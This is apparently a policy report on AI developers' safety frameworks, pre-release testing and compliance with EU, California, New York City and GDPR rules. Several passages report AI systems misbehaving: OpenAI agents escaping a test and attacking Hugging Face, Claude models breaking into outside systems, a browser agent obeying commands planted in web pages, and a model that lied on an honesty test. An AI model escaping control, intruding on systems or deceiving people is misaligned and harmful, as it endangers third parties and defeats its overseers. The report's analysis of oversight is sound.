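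Whether voluntary assessment counts as standard practice depends on how it is measured. Suppose a developer called Norvale released ten models last year. It tested its flagship for weapons-related abilities before launch, published the results a month later and did not assess the other nine. A survey of companies would count Norvale as assessing its models. A survey of releases would find assessments for 10% of them, and a survey of reports available on launch day would find none. The content of the assessments matters too, since Norvale's report might cover biological weapons in detail and never mention cyberattacks.

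Voluntary assessment can fairly be called standard if most developers assess most of their important releases, before launch, for the main harms those models could cause. Outsiders can rarely check this directly because they see only what developers publish, so they cannot tell a company that tests thoroughly but keeps the results private from one that never tests.

### Published safety frameworks

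Published safety frameworks are the easiest evidence of voluntary assessment to count. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one by February 2025. Three of them already had detailed frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had proposed such policies in 2023.

Four more companies later made the Seoul commitments, bringing the total to twenty. The number of published frameworks quadrupled in the months around the deadline, and METR counted twelve in March 2025, a month after the deadline. The December edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still counted twelve.

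METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now Z.ai). It treats two others as partial cases: IBM, which had summarised its existing practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung, whose framework covered AI that runs on devices. So, ten months after the deadline, 60% of the companies that promised a framework had produced one.

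A framework is only a plan for assessing models, and some plans are incomplete. METR checked twelve frameworks for nine elements. All twelve describe safeguards for release, but only nine set out when or how often the company will test its models. Only seven say the company intends to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, without which a dangerous model can pass by performing badly. The frameworks of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI contain all nine elements. These six companies are 30% of the signatories.

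The count also covers only signatories, who had volunteered. Including every developer of large models would lower the share with a framework, because all twelve frameworks on METR's list come from companies that made the Seoul commitments.

### Tests of the leading models

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to counting actual assessments. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, collected evidence on nine developers up to 3 June 2026 and asked seven outside experts to grade them. No company got an overall grade above C+. The grades are judgements, but anyone can check the underlying record of what each company had signed and published about its flagship model.

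| Developer and flagship model | Seoul commitments | Published safety framework | Published tests for biological and cyber dangers | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Signed | Yes | Yes | Signed |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Signed | Yes | Yes | Signed |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Signed | Yes | Yes | Signed |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Signed | Yes | Yes | Declined |
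| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Signed | Yes | Yes | Signed the safety chapter only |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | Signed | No | No | Signed |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | Signed | No | No | No public position |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 | Not signed | No | No | No public position |
| DeepSeek, V4 | Not signed | No | No | No public position |

All five American-owned developers had published tests, but the three Chinese developers and the one European developer had not. Z.ai did report that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on a benchmark for finding security flaws in real software, but it presented the score as a measure of ability and did not discuss what an attacker could do with the model.

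The four developers without published tests all offer open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Testing before release matters most for these models because the developer can't recall them. Such testing is possible, as OpenAI showed by publishing risk tests for its own open-weight models, gpt-oss, when it released them in August 2025.

Assessment is standard among Chinese developers because the law requires it before they offer many public services. The required assessments follow a national security standard and don't cover risks such as help with biological weapons, which no binding national rule addresses. The Future of Life Institute suggests that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary promises partly because they deal with their government through other channels.

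Mistral may have assessed its models more fully than the table shows, because under the EU's Code of Practice it would report to the AI Office on any model with systemic risk but could publish very little.

The five developers with published tests also differ. xAI had published nothing on whether Grok 4.1 could automate AI research, which the other leading developers treat as a serious risk. None of the five had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people do harm. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers finished only "after some period of broad internal use". Those tests came before release but too late to catch any risk that had already arisen inside the company.

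### Scores for promises and openness

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all sixteen companies that made the White House commitments of 2023 and 2024. It divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, answered from documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

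The average is a poor measure of risk assessment because some of the questions were about watermarks, bug bounties or education. Wang and colleagues found that only two of the sixteen companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had tested for misuse and other dangers in every area that the commitments named.

Some of the low scores are weaker evidence of broken commitments than they seem. Two researchers scored each company separately and at first agreed on only 76% of the answers, largely because the commitments were vague. Several signatories mainly build products on other companies' models, so parts of the commitments hardly applied to them. Only one commitment, on public reporting, called for companies to publish evidence of what they had done, so they could have kept the others without publishing proof.

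*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers a different mix of companies. It scores thirteen developers on 100 questions on topics such as training data, computing power, risks and use. The average score fell from 58 points in 2024 to 41 in 2025.

That fall doesn't establish that developers tested less, because the researchers had changed the questions, made several harder, and added companies that scored badly. The researchers also found that developers still tended to publish risk evaluations, though often with too little detail for anyone to repeat them. The decline in cooperation is more telling. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report on themselves, but only 30% did in 2025.

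IBM scored 95 points for transparency, the highest in the index's history, but METR doesn't count it among the companies with a framework for severe risks. A customer can learn a good deal about where IBM's training data came from, but much less about at what point IBM would hold back a dangerous model.

### Agents and ordinary businesses

Outside Brazil's bill, "AI agent" usually means software that carries out tasks such as booking a trip or editing files with little human involvement. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined what developers had published about 30 prominent agents by the end of 2025. The published material mentioned a safety framework for half of the agents. But developers had disclosed no results from their own safety tests for 25 agents, and there was no information about tests by outsiders for 23.

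Most of these agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which had tested the models. But tests of a model alone can miss the dangers of giving it access to a user's email and bank account. Only four of the agents had a system card (the developer's public report on tests, risks and safeguards) that covered the agent itself. OpenAI made two of the four, and Anthropic and Google made one each.

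Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation and no record of outside testing for Comet, a Perplexity browser that acts for its user and offers little chance to intervene once it has started. In 2025 security researchers discovered that Comet could carry out commands planted in a web page. A test before launch might have caught this, since such attacks were already well known.

Perplexity may have run tests that it didn't publish. Staufer and colleagues gave every developer four weeks to correct their entries, but the developers of only four agents replied with substantive comments. An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found plenty of information about what agents could do and little about their safety. The two editions chose agents by different criteria, so comparing them can't establish a trend.

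Even this index leaves out most ordinary businesses. To qualify, an agent had to attract many searches, or its developer had to be worth at least $1 billion or belong to one of several groups of prominent AI companies. A twenty-person company that sells a CV-ranking tool would not appear in any of these counts.

NIST's voluntary risk framework is the obvious starting point for a developer that wants to assess its own AI systems, but NIST neither certifies the companies that use it nor keeps a register of them. A survey asking only whether companies "use" the framework would mislead, because someone who had once read it could honestly answer yes. Researchers could instead draw companies at random from a business register and ask to see each one's latest assessment and its date. About 385 replies would estimate the share that do assessments to within five percentage points, provided that companies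 without one were as likely to reply as the others.

### Late and missing reports

In 2025, three leading developers released prominent models without a safety report. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March and published a model card, a short form of system card, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April and never published a system card for it. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and published a model card six weeks later, on 20 August.

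A developer that publishes a report late may still have tested its model on time. Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before launch and that the release was experimental. OpenAI's explanation was that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Both companies may have been right about the risk, but outsiders had to take their word for it when the information would have been most useful.

All three developers had published reports on their later flagships by the time the Future of Life Institute examined them in June 2026. xAI's card for Grok 4.1 is dated 17 November 2025, the day the model came out. For flagship models, the lapses of 2025 look like exceptions rather than the start of a retreat.

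Disputes have continued over whether updates need new assessments. On 12 February 2026 Google released a new version of Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 reasons for longer. It scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that when Google was asked whether it had published any, it replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro model. Google's model card for its next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did include tests in Deep Think mode.

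A developer chooses how to describe each release, and so decides whether it owes the public a report. "Experimental", "not a frontier model" and "the same underlying model" are reasonable descriptions of some releases. But if Norvale calls nine of its ten models minor, it can report on one and say that it has kept its promise in full. As Model Republic points out, no independent body settles disputes over these descriptions before a model is released.

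Nobody has published a full count of assessments by release, though much of the work would need only public documents. Researchers could list everything the twenty Seoul signatories released in a year, including updates, and record when each model came out, when its report appeared and which harms the report covered. Reports often omit test dates, so researchers would need the developers' help with those. To judge the reports' content, they could adapt the 65 criteria that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applied to twelve developers' frameworks.

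### What developers weakened

AI developers have retreated from their pledges to pause faster than from testing. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to certain dangers.

METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, five of them from 2026. In version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic replaced its commitment to a unilateral pause with a promise to consider one, depending on what competitors do. This change attracted the most criticism because Anthropic's framework had been the first. OpenAI had already reserved the right to relax its requirements in response to rivals in April 2025, when it also stopped treating persuasion as one of the dangers its framework tracks.

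Clauses of this kind can undermine each other. Suppose Norvale's framework allows it to release a model with weak safeguards if Calder has done so, and Calder's framework has the same clause about Norvale. Both companies are bound only until one of them releases such a model. Each also has to guess what the other is doing, and a company that wants to launch can easily convince itself that its rival is about to.

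Developers can answer that pausing alone achieves little if a less careful company takes the lead, and that an honest condition is better than a pledge nobody would keep. This is a fair defence of the change, but developers who make it accept the objection that competition can undo a voluntary commitment. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. According to the institute, neither offered to go first, and such a pause would depend on rivals in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms everyone could verify.

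Some developers also broadened their frameworks. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, and internal use. Meta added provisions on loss of control. Several leading developers now promise to look for more dangers than they did in 2024, though they commit to less if they find any.

METR's counts don't reflect this kind of change, because METR records a condition as present whether it is strict or full of exceptions. In December 2025 it listed all four companies among those whose frameworks contain conditions for halting development, and it was already using revised versions for two of them, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

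Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the institute's report as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a lasting replacement. That is accurate for pledges to pause but goes too far for assessment itself, since the same four companies were still testing their flagship models and publishing the results.

### Why some developers assess

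Developers began to assess risks before the EU and California laws applied, so they did not begin because a law had come into force. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before the first White House commitments. All twelve frameworks on METR's list existed by March 2025, but the EU's duty to assess systemic risk applied only from August 2025 and California's law from January 2026.

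Developers may have published these frameworks because they expected the law to require them. EU negotiators agreed on the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023, and only Anthropic's framework predates that agreement. Nine of the twelve appeared after the Seoul summit, when any large developer could already read what the EU was going to require. The Future of Life Institute also links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching deadlines in the EU and the United States. A company that knows it will need a framework in eighteen months has little reason to wait, since publishing early lets it get credit for acting voluntarily.

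Companies probably copied much of the form of their frameworks from earlier ones. METR proposed the idea, Anthropic tried it first, and later frameworks share most of its parts. The dangers they cover most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, even though the companies sell different products. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, has published guidance on how to implement such frameworks. Its six members averaged 74% in Wang and colleagues' scores, against 41% for the other ten companies. But the members are also among the richest developers and build the most capable models, so they might have scored well without the association.

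Companies that sell mainly to businesses were the most open in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which suggests that business customers ask questions and get answers. Among agents, however, those sold to businesses had the largest gaps, with information missing for 66% of the safety questions, compared with 44% for chat products. Makers of business agents mostly offer certificates of data security and legal compliance instead. A bank that buys an agent wants to know that its records won't leak, but it has less reason to ask whether the agent could help someone attack a hospital.

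Concern for reputation seems to have a limited effect on large developers. Wan and colleagues found that the five Frontier Model Forum members they scored all ranked in the middle, and inferred that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. The Seoul deadline fits this reading, because it came with a summit and a public list of names. After the summit, the companies that had missed the deadline faced little further pressure, and Mistral and Z.ai still had no published framework in June 2026.

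Each of these pressures affects some companies more than others. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that openness depends mainly on how much each company chooses to value it, not on industry-wide incentives. If the same is true of assessment, its continuation depends on the views of a few executives. A change of leadership can improve matters, as the institute's reviewers thought had happened at Meta, or make them worse.

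Laws now apply to the largest developers, so reports on their flagship models no longer show what they would do voluntarily, but reports on their models below the legal thresholds still can. California's law, for example, doesn't require a public risk report on a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU mainly requires a report to officials. If a developer keeps publishing full system cards for such models while its rivals publish none, it is probably doing so by choice.

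## What developers did once assessment became compulsory

The leading AI developers have mostly produced the documents that the new laws require. There is less evidence that they follow those documents, because the laws are so new. New York City's assessment duty for hiring tools and the EU's for personal data have longer records. Both left companies to decide whether they were covered, and authorities rarely checked.

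### Who signed the EU's Code

More than two dozen companies had signed the Code of Practice by the time the EU's duties began, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. Neither xAI nor Meta had changed its position, according to the Future of Life Institute's June 2026 index.

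Meta did not sign, but it has the same legal duties as the signatories. Signing also does not reliably show how much a developer publishes, since Meta had published tests of its flagship model for biological and cyber dangers and Mistral, a signatory, had not.

### The AI Office's first requests

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to use the AI Act to demand documents (Article 91), evaluate models (Article 92), order corrections (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), as 高 explains. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when those powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

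A unit of that size depends on tips. The AI Office has opened separate channels for members of the public with complaints, companies that build on someone else's model, and whistleblowers. If Norvale skipped a test that its safety framework required, its own engineers would know long before any official did.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their Article 55 duties, which include risk assessment. A company can be fined just for refusing a request, as Stan notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

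The requests went to more than thirty providers, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), an article on the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web. Some concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others covered copyright and transparency, and were aimed especially at providers that had avoided voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published a summary of their training data. If that account is right, some companies ignored the fairly simple duty to publish the summary during the year when they could not be fined for it.

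The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed incidents in the summer in which the companies' models broke into other organisations' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The AI Office sent the requests because it judged the documents the companies had volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments since, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

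Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test. But Stan reports that one of the two models involved was OpenAI's flagship, Sol, while California's attorney general describes them as experimental versions. The answer could depend on whether the version that escaped was on sale, used for other work inside the company, or used only for research.

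Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). By early December the Commission had announced no findings of a breach and no fines under the rules for general-purpose models. Four months is a short time for a technical investigation, so the lack of announcements is weak evidence about whether providers comply or how strict the Commission will be.

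Uuk describes an open letter in which three European organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computation and test results. Without that ability, the AI Office can tell whether Norvale answered a question, but it often can't tell whether the answer was true.

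### Separate documents for California

California lets large developers write their own safety frameworks and then requires them to follow those frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI each responded by writing a new document for regulators in addition to their existing policy.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, and kept its longer Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Model Republic, a publication of the watchdog group the Midas Project, calls the framework "significantly thinner" and says it defines levels of risk without binding Anthropic to particular safeguards at each level.

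A reasonable defence of this split is that a separate voluntary policy may preserve ambitious promises that lawyers would remove from any document that can lead to fines. But the law then enforces only the promises the company was most confident of keeping.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document addressing its legal duties, in May 2026. The contents list has risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the four risks that the EU's Code requires developers to assess. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion in its voluntary Preparedness Framework a year earlier, and the Midas Project says that framework has no assessment for loss of control either. The difference between the two frameworks is the clearest sign so far that regulation changed what a leading developer promised to assess. OpenAI says the new document applies relevant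 parts of its existing approach to "specific regulatory obligations".

Companies also revise their frameworks in ways readers may not notice. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of developers' frameworks and compared each change with the company's own account of it. Of the changes that altered what a company had to do, companies left 30% out of their accounts and described another 34% only vaguely, for example by mentioning a group of commitments without explaining how they had changed. Readers could properly identify the remaining 36% from the accounts.

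Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies failed to clearly announce 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The coding relied heavily on an AI model. Zhu individually reviewed about a third of the entries, but there was no independent second human coder. Many of the revisions predate the laws, so the figures cannot show whether legal duties made companies more or less open.

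California's requirements have a weakness. A developer must justify a material change to its framework, but it doesn't have to list each commitment it altered. Norvale could truthfully say that it had "updated its testing to reflect new research" without mentioning that it now tested half as often. A marked-up copy prevents this by showing each change, and Anthropic publishes one when it revises its voluntary policy. For the framework the law requires, it publishes a list of changes instead, but it has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so outsiders can't check the list.

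A related California law on training data is so loosely worded that companies can comply while publishing very little. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all posted the required documents. OpenAI's was short and general, and mentioned that the company also used synthetic data. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to its Gemini chatbot. Counting the companies that posted documents would show full compliance, but a musician reading Google's statement would learn almost nothing about whether the company had trained on her songs.

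### The complaints about OpenAI's releases

The Midas Project has several times accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Its first complaint, in February 2026, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that the Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misalignment (unintended behaviour) for a model with this rating, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

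OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards were needed only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one had not shown that ability (Fortune, 2026). It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". In response, Model Republic says OpenAI had admitted it had no robust way to test for long-range independence. If so, OpenAI relied on the model lacking an ability that the company could not reliably measure.

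The second complaint, which is easier to check, concerns OpenAI's commitment in its new legal framework to place each new model in a risk tier from one to three for each of the four dangers. The reports on the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September gave no tiers, according to Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026). OpenAI had published evaluations under its older Preparedness Framework, and had rated Astra's cyber risk "critical", the highest level.

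OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the legal document as explaining how its practices fit the regulations. This may answer the complaint about cyberattacks, since OpenAI published a result for them under the Preparedness Framework, but it is a weak answer on loss of control, which that framework doesn't cover. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers internally, but SB 53 also requires a public summary of the catastrophic risk assessments that a developer's framework calls for.

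If a court accepted all three violations alleged in September's complaint and counted each release as one violation, the maximum fine would be $3 million. That is about 0.0004% of OpenAI's value, which Model Republic puts at $730 billion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, so the number of violations is uncertain.

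### A lawsuit under older laws

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53.

The complaint alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days in July, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted the company. It accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies and misleading the public about its safeguards. It also says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents, according to Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests*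 (2026).

No court has ruled on these allegations. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. The company also said that since July it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

SB 53 did not cover the hack, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). OpenAI had originally opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the hack, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). Bonta's suit seeks any profits OpenAI made from the conduct and changes to its practices, which could cost the company far more than a $1 million fine.

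No public penalty under SB 53 itself has followed so far. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, says in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so officials have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and their own suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) is more favourable and treats the law as a first step that produces evidence for later policy. But it urges California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

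### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, post a summary of the results online and notify applicants. This is an outside audit of a tool in use, unlike a provider's self-assessment, but the employer still decides whether the law applies to it.

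For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for audit reports and notices to applicants posted by 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13.

This doesn't mean 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may have used no such tool, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the city's definition, which covers a tool only if its output replaces or substantially assists human judgement. The city's rules define those terms narrowly, so an employer could buy Norvale's ranking tool and avoid the audit by giving the ranking no more weight than the interview. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one evading the law.

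The city rarely checked whether employers were complying. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller found that the city department responsible for enforcement had received only two complaints in two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right office. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

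Each fine is small for a large employer: $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. Each day of use counts separately, so a year of daily use could cost more than $500,000, but an employer that expects no inspection has little reason to calculate that total.

### Impact assessments under the GDPR

The GDPR has required data protection impact assessments since 2018. A company must complete one before it processes personal data in a way likely to create a high risk for people. If it doesn't, it can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

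There is no reliable count of how many companies have complied, because they judge for themselves whether the risk is high and don't have to publish or register the assessment. They must consult the authority only if the assessment shows a high risk that they cannot reduce. Applicants rejected by Norvale's ranking tool would not be able to tell whether the company had assessed it.

Even prominent organisations have skipped assessments or done them badly. In 2020 the British government conceded that it had launched Test and Trace, its coronavirus contact-tracing programme, without the required assessment. That year Finland's data protection authority fined a water company €16,000 for tracking the location of employees' vehicles without an assessment. South Wales Police did assess its use of facial recognition, under a parallel rule for police, but the English Court of Appeal found that it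 had not properly assessed the risks to people's rights. These cases came to light through complaints or litigation, so they can't be used to estimate how often assessments are skipped or done badly.

The AI Act partly corrects this for certain users of high-risk systems, such as public bodies. From December 2027 they will have to assess effects on fundamental rights before using a system, and Uuk reports that they must send the results to the supervisory authority. Officials will then at least be able to count the assessments, and could compare them with public purchasing records to find organisations that sent nothing.

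### What separates compliance from evasion

| Duty | Who first decides whether it applies | Can outsiders see an omission? | Who has checked so far | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose models | The provider, mostly by a computation threshold; the Commission can also designate a model | Partly, because the detailed reports go to officials | The AI Office, by questioning more than thirty providers | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
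| California: SB 53 | The developer, by computation and revenue | Yes for frameworks and release reports, no for summaries on internal use | Mostly watchdogs and journalists | $1 million per violation |
| New York City: Local Law 144 | The employer, by how much weight it gives the tool | Only if they know that the employer uses a covered tool | The city, in a review of 32 companies | $1,500 per violation, counted daily |
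| GDPR: impact assessments | The company, by its own view of the risk | Usually not | Data protection authorities, often after a complaint | 2% of worldwide turnover or €10 million |

The size of the fine is the weakest explanation for compliance. The GDPR's maximum fine is far higher than California's, yet nobody knows how many companies carry out the assessments the GDPR requires. California's fine is tiny for a company like OpenAI, which published a framework anyway. Anyone can see whether a famous developer has published a framework, and not having one would embarrass the company.

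A clear rule about who is covered probably matters more. OpenAI can't easily deny that its revenue exceeds $500 million, while an employer in New York can redescribe how its recruiters use a ranking. Computation is harder for outsiders to verify, but an authority could demand the figure and check it.

Precise promises also make breaches easier to see. In August 2025, before California's law applied, xAI promised not to release a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK test. According to Model Republic, a week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Outsiders could spot the discrepancy because xAI had published a number. xAI's response also shows that a company can avoid even a precise rule if it decides which products the rule covers.

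Checking matters most for information that developers don't publish. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's framework with its public reports without special access, but it could not have checked the confidential summaries of internal risk that California also requires. The Hugging Face attack is an example of internal risk, since it began inside OpenAI's own test environment.

### Whether the laws changed conduct

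Brookings, an American research institute, observes that much of SB 53 writes into law what major companies already claimed to do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that four measures recur in American and foreign rules, including safety frameworks and risk assessments, both of which leading developers had adopted before the laws applied. These developers' reports on flagship models since January 2026 are therefore poor evidence that the laws changed their behavior.

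The best evidence that the law had an effect is what developers added to their documents. OpenAI now has written tiers for manipulation and loss of control, and Anthropic commits in its legal framework to providing a list of changes within 30 days, in wording that closely follows the statute. But the tiers are missing from OpenAI's later reports, which suggests that the law changed its documents more than its releases. Other improvements in 2026 followed the summer's hacks, which would have alarmed developers even without a law.

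Researchers could separate the law's effect from the general trend by comparing items within the same developers' documents. They might list ten items that SB 53 requires and ten similar items that it doesn't. Suppose large developers published an average of five of the required items before the law and eight afterwards, while the optional items rose from four to five. The general trend would explain about one of the three additional required items, and the law could plausibly explain the other two. The baseline period should end well before September 2025, when the governor signed the bill, because companies may have prepared early.

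The EU allows another comparison because its duties began a year before its fines. If many providers published their training-data summaries only after August 2026, the threat of a fine probably prompted them, since the duty alone had not. Publication by August 2025 would reflect the duty or the providers' own habits, but not the fines.

Both comparisons count documents, so they don't show whether the laws made releases safer. To learn that, an authority would need internal records of how often a developer delayed, restricted or cancelled a model because of an assessment, before and after the duty began. The AI Office can demand such records from providers in the EU. It would have to request them in the same form from every large provider, including those that had no incident last summer.

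## Whether a developer's own assessment can be relied on

Internal records would show how often an assessment stopped a release, but not whether the assessment was right. Critics consider self-assessment too weak whether the law requires it, rewards it or leaves it optional, because the people judging a product work for the company that profits from its release. Defenders usually reply that only the developer has the access and skill to find out what a new model can do. In 2026 outsiders saw enough of Anthropic's and OpenAI's work to check both claims against some evidence.

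### How a stake in the result matters

An assessor with a stake in the result can mislead without lying, by choosing which estimates to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than in earlier years. Its main measure, based on benchmark scores, came to 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A developer could publish only the lowest estimate to calm regulators, or only the highest to excite investors.

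A company may also describe the same events differently to different readers. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into real outside systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. According to a critic's list of complaints reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later walked the letter back. Yet in its own alignment assessment in September, the company judged the models' behaviour misaligned. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has accepted that the company could have handled the letter better.

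### What only the developer can do

Outsiders with little access often can't reach a conclusion without the developer's help. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tested it through an API on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had evaluated, so the tasks were too easy to show the limits of its abilities. METR judged that the model probably still couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on trends in earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

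The search for more break-ins provides evidence both for and against relying on a developer's own assessment. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, its staff noticed a set the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. They found no further cases as serious.

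Without the outside request, the fourth incident might have gone undetected. But no visiting team could have done the second search by hand, since a person reading one transcript a minute without a break would need more than 900 years. A weakness of the method is that Anthropic relied on one version of Claude to find misconduct by other versions.

Developers sometimes volunteer damaging facts that an outsider would not have known to ask about. In its risk report of August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring, and that it had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists these among several such admissions. They are evidence of candour, but readers cannot tell what the company left out.

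### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI is the best recent example of a developer acting on its own bad results. In August 2026, its internal evaluations could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" cyberattack abilities. The company expanded its testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). When it released GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI described a new alignment evaluation that could block a model even from internal use.

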